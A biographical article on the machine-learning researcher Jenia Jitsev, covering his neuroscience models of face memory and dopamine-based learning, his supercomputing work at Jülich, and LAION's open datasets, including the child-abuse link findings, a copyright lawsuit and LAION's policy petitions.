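# Jenia Jitsev: from computational neuroscience to LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre

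## Education and models of learning in the brain

Jenia (Evgueni) Jitsev is a machine-learning researcher in Germany. He heads the Scalable Learning and Multi-Purpose AI Lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and is a co-founder and the scientific lead of LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. He works on foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data (pre-training) and then adapt to many tasks. Jitsev wants these models to be open, meaning that their weights, the numbers they acquire in training, are public. LAION aims for a fuller openness, in which the training data and code are public too. According to *Jenia Jitsev*, a profile by Helmholtz, the association of research centres to which Jülich belongs, the models he and his team at LAION developed have more than 100 million downloads.

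Jitsev came to this work from neuroscience. His early research was on unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabeled data, in models of the brain. The curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, *On the Self-organization of a Hierarchical Memory for Compositional Object Representation* (2010), records his education and early posts. He studied computer science with a minor in psychology at the University of Bonn from October 2000 to April 2006. That July he joined the Institute for Neuroinformatics at Ruhr University Bochum, and from then until mid-2009 he worked on DAISY, an EU project on circuits of the neocortex. In June 2007 he moved to Goethe University Frankfurt, where he began his doctorate in December. From July 2009 to March 2010 he worked at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies. His supervisor there was the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, who had helped create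 a well-known method of face recognition. In May 2010 Jitsev took a post at the Max Planck Institute for Neurological Research in Cologne.

### A memory for faces

Neuroscientists had good evidence that the visual cortex breaks complex objects into simpler, reusable parts, but little idea how the brain builds up a store of these parts without being told what it is looking at. Jitsev addressed this question with a working model, using faces as the test case. Jitsev and von der Malsburg (2009) had published the core of the model a year before the thesis in *Experience-driven formation of parts-based representations in a model of layered visual memory*, where they trained a simulated network on photographs of 40 people without identity labels.

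The network learned from one view of each person, with a neutral expression. Software had already marked six points around the eyes, nose and mouth. At each point the researchers applied Gabor filters, small wave patterns that each respond to edges of a particular orientation and scale, much as cells in the early visual cortex do. The filters covered five frequencies and eight orientations, giving 40 numbers per point, so the network received each face as 240 numbers, without the person's name.

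The lower layer has six modules, one for each point on the face, with 20 units each. A unit represents a tightly coupled group of excitatory neurons. The upper layer is a single module of 40 units, matching the number of people. Because each lower module has only 20 units for 40 people, some people must share a kind of nose or eye. Connections run from the lower layer to the upper layer, between the lower modules, and from the upper layer back down. At the start, the connections are all alike and hold no information.

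Processing goes in cycles of 25 milliseconds, the tempo of the brain's fast gamma rhythm. Each cycle presents one face, and within it the units of each module compete until one is left. Leaving outside input aside, the activity p of a unit follows the equation

τ dp/dt = αp²(1 − p) − βp³ − λν(p_max − p)p

where τ sets the speed. The first term is self-excitation and the second a brake on it. The third is inhibition within the module. It grows with the unit's distance from the strongest unit, p_max, which escapes it because its own distance is zero. The factor ν rises during each cycle from almost 0 towards 1. With the values Jitsev and von der Malsburg chose (α = β = 1, λ = 2), active units settle at 0.5. Suppose one of two such units slips behind the other by a small gap d. The first two terms close the gap at a rate of 0.5d, and the inhibition widens it at a rate of νd. As long as ν is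 below 0.5, both units survive. Once ν passes 0.5 the laggard falls away, and the module ends the cycle with a single winner.

Input from the photograph adds to a unit's activity, while input from the sideways and downward connections multiplies the unit's self-excitation. A unit's activity therefore grows faster when the unit fits the choices under way in the other modules. If a nose could belong to either of two people, the network settles on the one who matches the eyes and mouth.

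Two slow processes turn these contests into a memory. One is synaptic plasticity, a change in the strength of single connections. Active connections into a highly active unit become stronger, those into a moderately active unit become weaker, and those into a quiet unit don't change. As a result, the winner and the runner-up become less alike, and features that many faces share lose weight relative to features that distinguish them. The other process, homeostatic regulation, lowers the excitability of a whole unit if it has won too often and raises it if the unit has been silent for a long time. Without this regulation, a few units could end up responding to everyone.

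Jitsev ran the network for 500,000 cycles, or about three and a half hours of simulated time, showing it each photograph some 12,500 times. The lower modules learned a vocabulary of facial parts, with sideways connections linking the parts of each face, and each unit at the top came to respond to one person. The memory also worked in reverse, so activating a single identity unit brought back all the parts of that person's face within about 5 milliseconds, with no picture present. The researchers used names only for scoring. They noted which person each unit had responded to most strongly during learning and counted a mismatch as an error.

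While learning was still going on, the error on the training photographs fell to just under 5%. To see what the sideways and downward connections were worth, the researchers trained a second network with upward connections only. It reached the same level, but took about 150,000 cycles where the full network took 100,000. They then froze all connections and tested both networks on new views, some of them from a second session two weeks after the first. Jitsev and von der Malsburg reported these shares of wrongly identified faces:

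| View | Full network | Upward connections only |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (the training view) | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Smiling | 6.06% | 5.72% |
| Sad | 4.02% | 3.75% |
| Two weeks later, neutral | 1.64% | 1.75% |
| Two weeks later, smiling | 13.41% | 18.42% |
| Two weeks later, sad | 8.74% | 13.68% |

The extra connections reduce errors by 27% and 36% when both the day and the expression differ from training, but they do not help when a face looks much as it did in training.

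The good results with 40 people did not carry over to larger tests. In the thesis, Jitsev repeated the training with 120 people. The network still recognised every training photograph, but it got 38% of the smiling faces wrong, and 60% of the smiling faces from the later session. With 1,000 people and only the lower layer, the error rate on faces with a changed expression was 71%. Jitsev had expected such results because the network samples a face at only six points. He thought that more points would make it fit for practical use, but he reported no test with more.

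### Replay without input

The trained network keeps cycling when it receives no picture. Each cycle produces a pattern of winners that is sometimes a stored face and sometimes a new mixture of parts. Jitsev likened this to the replay of recent activity that neuroscientists had recorded in the sleeping brain. He left the network in this state for a while with every synapse held fixed, then tested it again. Recognition had improved, with error on the unfamiliar views falling by up to 40%.

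Since no connection had changed, the improvement had to come from homeostatic regulation, the only adaptive process still running. During learning, the units come to differ in excitability, because each unit's excitability depends on how often it has won recently. A more excitable unit then has an advantage in every contest. In a hypothetical example, a familiar photograph gives the right identity unit a support of 0.9 and a rival 0.3, so an advantage of 0.2 for the rival doesn't change the outcome. But if a smiling view of the same person gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the same advantage makes the rival win by 0.6 to 0.5, although the connections still favour the right person.

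During replay, no photograph is present to favour the units for any particular person, so the more excitable units win too often. They then become less excitable, while units that rarely win become more excitable. Within about 6,000 cycles, or 150 seconds of simulated time, excitability was almost equal among the units in each layer. This helps most with unfamiliar views, because the evidence for the right person is weakest there.

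Jitsev checked the explanation by manually setting all units in a module to the same excitability, without replay, and got a similar improvement. He also varied the replay so that the units' common excitability ended up higher, lower or roughly unchanged, and the benefit stayed the same.

Replay corrects a bias here and teaches the network nothing new about faces. The "before" measurement came straight after learning, with regulation switched off, when the network was most biased. The bias also wore off when Jitsev left regulation on and showed new photographs repeatedly. On smiling faces from the later session, the error fell from 47.75% in the first round of 40 pictures to 11.62% after the third. (The errors in the table above also come from tests with regulation running, so they are lower than they would be after a single first look.) The advantage of replay is that it balances the network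 without showing it the test pictures.

Jitsev proposed that real sleep might work this way. The chemistry of deep sleep is unfavourable to strengthening individual synapses, yet people often do better after it on things they learned before. A quick, general levelling of excitability would fit both facts. Jitsev presented this in the thesis as a prediction for experimenters to test.

### Reward, punishment and dopamine

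The face network learned only from its visual input. In his Cologne years, Jitsev worked with the neuroscientists Abigail Morrison and Marc Tittgemeyer on reinforcement learning, which is learning from the rewards and punishments that follow actions. They studied the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain that help to select actions. Jitsev, Morrison and Tittgemeyer (2012) presented a network in *Learning from positive and negative rewards in a spiking neural network model* at a conference in Brisbane that June. *Learning from Delayed Reward und Punishment in a Spiking Neural Network Model* (Jitsev, Abraham, Morrison and colleagues, 2012) described a network that had to handle delayed outcomes.

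That network has a critic, which estimates how well things will turn out from the present situation, and an actor, which picks the next move. Its units emit pulses as neurons do. Both parts learn from the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the critic expected and how matters stand one step later:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected outcome from the present state s, r is the reward on the way to the next state s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent moves from a square worth 0.5 to one worth 0.8 without receiving a reward. The prediction error is then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. This is better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate for the first square to 0.522, using a learning rate of 0.1. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine release carries this error signal in the brain.

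Punishment is harder for neurons to represent than reward. If the agent steps from a square worth 0 into a punishment of −1 that ends the trial, the error is −1 and the square's estimated value should fall to −0.1. But a firing rate cannot go below zero, so a single population that encodes value as its firing rate cannot represent this estimate.

The anatomy of the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, suggests a solution. The model divides the striatum's main type of neuron into two populations, one with D1 dopamine receptors and one with D2 receptors. Experiments had indicated that high dopamine levels strengthen synapses on D1 neurons and weaken those on D2 neurons, while low levels do the reverse. Jitsev and his co-authors therefore used the D1 population to represent expected reward and the D2 population to represent expected punishment.

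In simplified form, dopamine drops after the bad step. The D1 estimate stays at zero and the D2 estimate rises to 0.1, so expected reward minus expected punishment gives the required −0.1. The next time the agent enters that square from a neutral neighbour, the error is 0.9 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.09, so the negative value spreads back to squares from which the agent can still turn away.

Jitsev and colleagues tested the network in a grid world, a board of squares on which a simulated agent has to find a distant goal. They reported that it learned to reach the goal and avoid punishments, which an earlier model without the two populations had not managed. By 2013 the group had a fuller version, with the two populations in both the actor and the critic, and with simulated dopamine neurons that computed the error from the two expectations. It worked on boards of different sizes and with different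 delays of reward and punishment. The models offer a reason why the striatum might contain two populations with opposite plasticity, but experiments are needed to test whether animals use them in this way. The researchers also thought the network could help show how the loss of dopamine in Parkinson's disease reorganises the basal ganglia. In 2013 Jitsev moved to Forschungszentrum Jülich, at first to do research in neuroscience and medicine, according to Helmholtz.

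### What machines lacked in 2010

Jitsev had an engineer's interest in the brain from the start. In the thesis, Jitsev wrote that no artificial system was flexible enough to learn a task without heavy supervision by a human operator. Most designers still built the intermediate steps they knew to be useful into their systems by hand. He compared BigDog, then one of the most advanced walking robots, with the sea slug *Aplysia*. The slug has about 20,000 neurons and is capable of all the basic forms of learning. The robot learned only how to move its legs, and a person had to guide it along its route.

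Jitsev criticised two methods in machine vision. HMAX, a layered network modelled on the visual cortex, recognised objects well, but its signals ran only upward, so it could not use the whole object to correct a mistake about a part. It learned one layer at a time, and its top stage needed labels. Elastic graph matching, which von der Malsburg had worked on, described a face as a net of local features. People picked those features by hand, and the program stored each person separately, so faces could not share parts. Jitsev called the fault common to both methods "representational poverty", meaning that their form of description left out relations between parts and learning could not restore them. He found similar difficulties with learning in the convolutional and deep belief networks of the day. He made these judgements in 2010. Within a few years, convolutional networks trained on large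 sets of labelled pictures had taken over object recognition, even though their signals ran only upward.

He acknowledged several gaps in his network. It could not find a face by itself, since software had to mark the six points first, and it could not learn that a face stays the same when it shifts, turns or changes size. He proposed an extra layer to store how the parts are arranged in space. The network was also prone to catastrophic forgetting. If some of the stored people stopped appearing, newer faces would probably overwrite them. He suggested that replay with synaptic plasticity switched on, as part of a full cycle of waking and sleep, might refresh the old traces. The network did not use reward either, so he proposed that dopamine should shift the thresholds at which a synapse strengthens or weakens, an idea close to the one he soon built into the basal ganglia models.

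## The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, the lab and present positions

Jitsev worked on neuroscience and medicine for his first four years at Forschungszentrum Jülich. In 2017, according to Helmholtz, he moved within the research centre to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JSC). The 2009 face network had 160 units, but by 2021 he was training networks with up to 928 million weights, which require a different kind of computer.

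JSC runs some of the largest computers in Germany. Scientists from many fields use them, for example to simulate materials, the climate or the brain. The federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia fund Forschungszentrum Jülich, and researchers who want time on the big machines apply for it with a proposal. Much of Jitsev's work has run on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer built from nodes with four graphics processors (GPUs) each. GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks, and engineers call chips used in this way accelerators. The money for his computing time there came from the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the alliance of Germany's three national computing centres. (JSC shut down the neighbouring JUWELS Cluster, which relied mainly on conventional processors, on 5 November 2026.)

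The newer machine is JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. It has almost 24,000 Nvidia chips suited to AI and cost about 500 million euros, according to the state's science ministry, MKW NRW (2025). EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, paid half, and the German federal government and the state paid a quarter each. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Thomas Lippert, JSC's director, told reporters at the launch that it was the first machine in Europe able to compete internationally in training AI models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches supercomputer to boost AI development*.

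### Why large models need many linked chips

For *Effect of Pre-Training Scale on Intra- and Inter-Domain … Transfer Learning* (2021), Cherti and Jitsev trained their larger network on 14 million photographs. The run took about 81 hours on 256 GPUs of JUWELS Booster, or some 20,700 GPU-hours, which would have taken a single GPU roughly two years.

To share the work, each GPU holds a full copy of the network. At every step, the program takes a batch of 4,096 pictures and deals them out, 16 to each GPU. Each GPU works out how the weights should change to reduce the error on its own 16 pictures. The GPUs then average their results and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. In simplified form, with K GPUs, the weights w change as

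w ← w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

where g₁ is the gradient from the first GPU, the list of slopes of the error with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

The averaging is why the chips need fast links. A gradient for 928 million weights takes up about 3.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The network went through the 14 million photographs 90 times, taking about 308,000 steps in 81 hours, or about one per second. The GPUs therefore had to combine gigabytes of results every second, and over a slow connection they would have spent most of the time waiting. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight. No GPU in JUWELS Booster can hold that much, so the model has to be split across several chips.

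Jitsev has to apply for time on the Jülich machines, as scientists elsewhere can. Working inside the centre brings him close to the people who run the machines and gives him more ways to get access to them. For the 2021 study, JSC added time on another computer, JUSUF, under an offer for COVID-19 research. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), a later study from his group, acknowledges storage at JSC, time that JSC helped to grant on its machine JURECA, early access to JEDI, the prototype of JUPITER, and support from JSC staff, whom it names. Another JSC team reports in Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *SDL Applied Machine Learning* that it has run a training job on 3,072 GPUs, so Jitsev has colleagues with experience of jobs on that scale.

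A researcher without access to a public supercomputer would have to rent GPUs. At a hypothetical two euros per GPU-hour, the 81-hour run alone would cost about 41,000 euros, before any failed attempts. Even JSC's resources are limited. Cherti and Jitsev wrote that their computing budget did not allow a larger network, and the 2025 study also needed time on LEONARDO, a supercomputer in Italy.

### The lab and its study of transfer

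Jitsev's lab at JSC, abbreviated SLAMPAI, includes Mehdi Cherti, Marianna Nezhurina and Gijs Wijngaard. The group works on open foundation models and their datasets, efficient training on supercomputers, and ways to check that the models work as they should. According to Helmholtz, Jitsev aims for models that are easier to scale and that others can reproduce, with full information about their training and testing.

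The 2021 study was an early step in this direction. Researchers already knew that larger networks pre-trained on more data do better at transfer learning, where a model applies what it has learned from one dataset to another. But most of the evidence came from similar datasets, such as two sets of everyday photographs. Cherti and Jitsev used chest X-rays to test whether scale also helps when the datasets are very different. An earlier study had found that pre-training on photographs made no significant difference for medical images, but it had used no dataset or network larger than the standard ones.

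They compared two ResNets, a widely used type of convolutional network, one with 26 million weights and the other with 928 million. For photographs they used ImageNet-1k, with 1.4 million labelled pictures, and ImageNet-21k, with 14 million. For X-rays they merged four public collections, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and NIH Chest X-ray14, into a set of 873,000 images from 229,000 patients. Nobody had combined them on this scale before. The collections do not all label the same diseases, so the researchers trained only on labels that the merged collections had in common.

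After pre-training, they replaced the last layer of each network and continued training on a target dataset, adjusting all the weights. The "full-shot" tests used the target's whole training set, while the "few-shot" tests used between 1 and 500 examples per class. They ran each experiment five times to see how much the results varied. When the target was one of the four big X-ray collections, they left that collection out of the X-ray pre-training.

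For photographs, larger networks and datasets nearly always improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the small network reached 75.9% accuracy after pre-training on ImageNet-1k. The larger dataset raised this to 82.5%, the larger network to 83.9%, and both together to 88.5%. The gain was greatest when there were few examples. With one or five per class, the larger scale added 20 to 30 percentage points in some cases. On a set of pet pictures, though, the large network scored about 93% with either dataset.

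The table gives full-shot results on X-rays. The score for the first four targets is the AUC, the probability, in percent, that a network rates a random image with a disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50. The score for the last two targets, which are much smaller datasets, is accuracy.

| X-ray target | Small network, ImageNet-1k | Large network, ImageNet-21k | Large network, merged X-rays |
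|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Chest X-ray14 | 75.5 | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| PadChest | 76.7 | 83.9 | 75.2 |
| CheXpert | 84.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 85.4 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| COVIDx (16,000 images) | 76.3 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| Tuberculosis (800 images) | 79.8 | 80.8 | 90.9 |

On the four large targets, scaling up the pre-training on photographs improved X-ray diagnosis by 2 to 7 points. More surprisingly, on two of these targets the large network pre-trained on photographs of animals, plants and objects did about as well as the one pre-trained on X-rays, and on the other two it did clearly better. Cherti and Jitsev concluded that enough generic pictures can remove the need for a large medical dataset, which is often unavailable.

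The last two rows are evidence against generalizing that conclusion. On the small targets, the X-ray networks were ahead by 4 and 10 points, and each collection added to the X-ray source improved the tuberculosis result, from 79.0% with CheXpert alone to 90.9% with all four. Medical pre-training was still useful for datasets of this size, such as a hospital's own collection of a few hundred images. Few-shot tests on X-rays showed no clear benefit from scale with either kind of source, and the results varied widely from run to run.

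ImageNet-21k also has 16 times as many pictures as the merged X-ray set, so the comparison mixes the effect of image type with that of dataset size and cannot show how 14 million X-rays would have done. Cherti and Jitsev pointed out that their rule for choosing the training settings came from work on photographs and may have favoured photographs, and that they had tried only one family of networks. They wanted to use datasets larger than ImageNet-21k, but these, such as JFT-300M with its 300 million pictures, were proprietary. They hoped that further experiments would lead to scaling laws for transfer, formulas that predict how much a bigger model or dataset will help. Jitsev later made scaling laws a main line of research.

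In a second project from these years, *A Comparative Study on Generative Models for High Resolution Solar Observation Imaging*, Cherti, Czernik and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of image generator on 40,000 ultraviolet images of the Sun from a NASA observatory. Two generators from a family known for realistic faces failed to draw coronal loops, the fine arches in the Sun's atmosphere. Two other types succeeded, and in a small test solar physicists could not tell their pictures from real ones. One of the successful generators used a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs to judge its output. When the researchers gave that network random weights instead, the generator still drew a round Sun, but its loops were no longer convincing. Here, too, features learned from everyday pictures were useful in a remote scientific field. The lab published the code for both projects.

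### The ELLIS unit and the European projects

Since 2026 Jitsev has also been a co-director of the ELLIS Unit NRW (North Rhine-Westphalia). ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers founded in 2018 and organised in local units. ELLIS's *Unit NRW* gives the unit's founding date as 1 April 2026. Juergen Gall of the University of Bonn coordinates the unit as director, and ELLIS lists seven co-directors, with Jitsev representing Forschungszentrum Jülich. The University of Bonn's announcement of 21 May, *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026), lists his affiliations as Jülich and LAION. Seven universities founded the unit together with Jülich, and it is to include more than 40 principal investigators and over 300 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

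The unit's research agenda starts with open foundation models. Like LAION, the unit wants the data, models and source code to be open, reasoning that people have better grounds to trust a model if others can reproduce it from scratch. Its members also plan to make models more reliable in rare events and in healthcare, and to adapt them for robots in home care and farming. The unit is only eight months old, so these are still plans.

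Forschungszentrum Jülich is a partner in two EU projects that develop open AI models. OpenEuroLLM began on 1 February 2025 and is building language models for European languages. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates its 20 institutions and companies. ELLIOT started in July 2025 with 25 million euros and runs until June 2029. Its 30 partners, including JSC, want to develop open models that handle text, images, video, sensor readings and satellite data together, and to publish the datasets and training methods, according to ELLIS's *New EU Project ELLIOT Aims to Advance Multimodal Generalist Foundation Models* (2025). The project planned from the start to work closely with LAION, according to *ELLIOT* (2025), an announcement by CISPA, a German partner.

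Jitsev takes part in both as a researcher, and they help fund his work. He and Nezhurina acknowledge the two grants in *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), on reference models for comparing training datasets, and in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), on training data for AI agents. In both papers they also acknowledge funding from the German research ministry, including a grant for WestAI, an AI service centre.

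OpenEuroLLM counts reference models of this kind among the results of its first year. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) also reports MixtureVitae, a text dataset made with LAION and others from permissively licensed sources. The project describes it as the first such dataset to match or beat strong datasets that are not limited to these sources. By March 2026 the consortium had secured time on four large European supercomputers and was planning a model with 8 billion parameters. Hajič said that finding enough computing power for the final models was still a significant challenge. LAION had wanted to address this shortage with a public computing facility for AI.

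## Co-founding LAION and leading its science

LAION grew out of an online chat server for AI enthusiasts in 2021. OpenAI had just presented DALL-E, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg, said in a 2023 Bloomberg feature carried by Gulf News that he had feared one, two or three companies would come to control such technology. In Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), an interview with Jitsev and Cherti, Jitsev said they had wanted a freely available model of this kind so that scientists could examine it properly. They soon found people online with the same aim.

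LAION's *Team* lists five founders. Schuhmann is the organisational lead, Jitsev the scientific lead and Richard Vencu the engineering lead. Robert Kaczmarczyk handles community, medical and operational matters, and Romain Beaumont builds open models and software tools. The page lists Cherti and two programmers, Theo Coombes and Aarush Katta, separately as "founding members". Falling Walls, a science foundation that later gave the group an award, lists seven founding members in *LAION*, including Jan Ebert but not Coombes or Katta. Jitsev is on both lists. Helmholtz calls him "Scientific Director", apparently for the same role.

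The members worked without pay, and some ran the software on their own computers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a one-off donation in 2021. Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, joined the chat and offered to pay for computing power. Schuhmann recalled that the group was very sceptical, but about four weeks later it had cloud GPUs that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000.

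### From web pages to billions of image links

OpenAI had published CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, but kept back the 400 million image-caption pairs it had used for training. LAION built a public substitute. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, with Jitsev among the nine authors, described the procedure:

1. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with an alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. The alt-text served as the caption.
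2. They downloaded the images and dropped duplicates, captions of fewer than five characters and image files under five kilobytes.
3. They used CLIP to turn each image and each caption into a list of numbers and computed how similar the two lists were.
4. They dropped every pair with a similarity below 0.3, a threshold they had chosen by looking at examples. They also used CLIP's numbers to filter out illegal content.
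5. They published the web address of each remaining image with its caption and some further data, but not the image itself.

The score in step 3 is the cosine similarity of the image's list u and the caption's list v:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. For example, with two numbers per list, an image (3, 4) and a caption (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, so the pair stays. A caption (4, −2) scores only 0.18 with the same image, so that pair is removed.

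LAION-400M came out in August 2021 with 413 million pairs. The group also released a program that can download 100 million of the images in 20 hours on a single computer, so anyone with enough storage could download the whole set in three or four days.

LAION-5B followed in March 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) reported in *LAION-5B* that about 300 small rented machines worked in parallel, each handling 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take four to six months. The CLIP filter, now set at 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else, cut some 50 billion images to 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion had captions in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion had captions with no clear language, often names of products or places. The English part was more than 20 times the size of any other public dataset of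 its kind.

Automation made this cheap, but it also meant that nobody looked through the pictures. The researchers labelled about 3% of the pictures as probably unsuitable for viewing at work, but left them in so that others could study how to filter such material. They strongly advised using the dataset only for academic research. The filter also passed on whatever biases CLIP had picked up from OpenAI's undisclosed data. In the Helmholtz interview, Jitsev said that later tests had also worked without the filter, although performance was worse, and that more data might make up for the loss.

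According to the paper's statement of contributions, Jitsev organised the scientific work, planned experiments and provided general supervision. He also obtained computing time and storage, and worked on the manuscript and its ethical and social content. Schuhmann led the project and built prototypes of most components, Vencu designed the system, and Beaumont built and ran the software that prepared the data. Jitsev's role was therefore mainly to turn a volunteer collection into a tested scientific resource, and his post at Jülich helped with that. The group trained its own CLIP models on JUWELS Booster to find out whether public data could replace OpenAI's private data. Its best model identified 75.2% of ImageNet pictures without training on examples of that task (zero-shot), compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning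 conference.

The dataset's best-known product is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Mostaque's company, Stability AI, launched in 2022. It was trained entirely on parts of LAION-5B, with 237,000 steps on the English pairs at low resolution, then 194,000 on a high-resolution selection and 905,000 on pictures that a program had rated attractive. Google used LAION data for its generators Imagen and Parti, according to Gulf News.

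In 2023, Falling Walls named LAION its Science Breakthrough of the Year in the science and innovation management category. Helmholtz describes the group's models, which have been downloaded more than 100 million times, as the basis of well-known image generators. One person or program can download a model many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

### Links to images of child abuse

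In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images with databases of known abuse material, so they did not have to view any of it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. The validated total was 1,008 links.

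That is a tiny share of 5.85 billion, but the Stanford group thought the images probably made it easier for AI tools to produce harmful pictures, and that they compounded the abuse of victims who appeared repeatedly, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel said that a scrape of the whole internet, if anyone made one at all, should have stayed within a research operation and not been released openly without much more rigorous attention.

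LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December (LAION, 2023). It declared "zero tolerance" for illegal content and pointed out that it had filtered the data before release and offered only links. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner, but it would not have repaired the filter. LAION had also received an earlier warning in April, when a Bloomberg feature reported child nudity in the dataset. Schuhmann replied that he knew of none and had not reviewed the data in great depth.

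The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) described comparing the fingerprints (hashes) of its images with more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. It called this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound does not cover abuse images that nobody had catalogued, since the check could not detect them. LAION also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported. It concluded that automatic filters alone were not reliable enough and urged other laboratories to use hash lists, as the Stanford group had also recommended.

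### The photographer's lawsuit

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in LAION's data and asked for their removal. LAION replied that it held no copies, only links to publicly available files, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). But the CLIP filter needs the image itself, so LAION had to download each picture once. Kneschke's lawsuit is about the copy LAION made of one photograph, which it downloaded from the website of a picture agency that prohibited automatic downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

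The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024, and the city's higher court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, as it announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). The appeal court relied on two exceptions in German copyright law, according to the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. Section 60d allows automated analysis of protected works for scientific research, and LAION qualified as a non-commercial research association. Section 44b allows such analysis more generally, unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. The court held that the agency's ban in ordinary language was not enough, heise's *AI Training* reported.

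The judges allowed a further appeal because Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had never ruled on copyright and AI training. The court heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Urheberrecht* (2026). Its decision is due on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) on the small news site Zeitgeistish. LAION has won at both levels so far. A company that trains a commercial product on the same pictures could not rely on the research exception.

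### The petition and the open letter

On 29 March 2023, while a widely discussed open letter was calling for a pause in developing large AI models, LAION called for development to continue. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which Jitsev co-authored, asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a public research facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The facility would have at least 100,000 accelerators and produce open models as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Elected institutions would oversee it. Attached safety laboratories, with security levels like those in biology, would handle high-risk work.

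JUWELS had about 4,000 GPUs. Cherti had said that even comparatively small pre-training runs quickly need 300,000 GPU-hours. That would take about three days on all of JUWELS, or three hours on the proposed facility if the work divided perfectly. Even JUPITER has only about a quarter as many chips as the petition called for. The petition gave no price, but the think tank Centre for Future Generations estimated that its own later "CERN for AI" plan would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years. LAION's petition drew 3,627 signatures, and the organisers never submitted it, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023).

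A month later, LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* warned that the draft AI Act could make open research in Europe impossible if it treated every foundation model as high-risk. The letter asked for rules proportionate to risk, exemptions from rules meant for closed commercial services, and, again, public supercomputers. Jitsev signed as a supporter, as did the ELLIS network and many professors. A second letter that September, which LAION summarised in *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), urged lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models.

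### Does openness make AI safer?

LAION's safety argument starts from the premise that outsiders cannot trace a model's faults without access to both the model and its training data. Thiel's work supports this. He could check LAION-5B because its links were public, while nobody outside OpenAI could do the same with the data behind DALL-E 2. But the premise only justifies giving qualified examiners access, which a developer can do without publishing everything.

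The argument also assumes that many independent examiners will find what the makers miss. LAION compares this to Linux, the free operating system, whose flaws a worldwide community finds and repairs. LAION's own history provides some evidence for this, because criticism of LAION-400M led the group to label offensive content better in LAION-5B. Openness also made it possible for Thiel to discover the abuse links in LAION-5B, but the dataset had been public for 21 months before Thiel reported them.

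The petition also assumes that holding back public research would not stop powerful models, because companies and states would continue in secret. Schuhmann told Sifted that slowing AI down by law was "a lost battle". This is a good argument against a pause that only public laboratories observe. If the pause also bound companies, the argument would depend on a prediction that governments could not enforce it, and the petition offers no evidence for that prediction.

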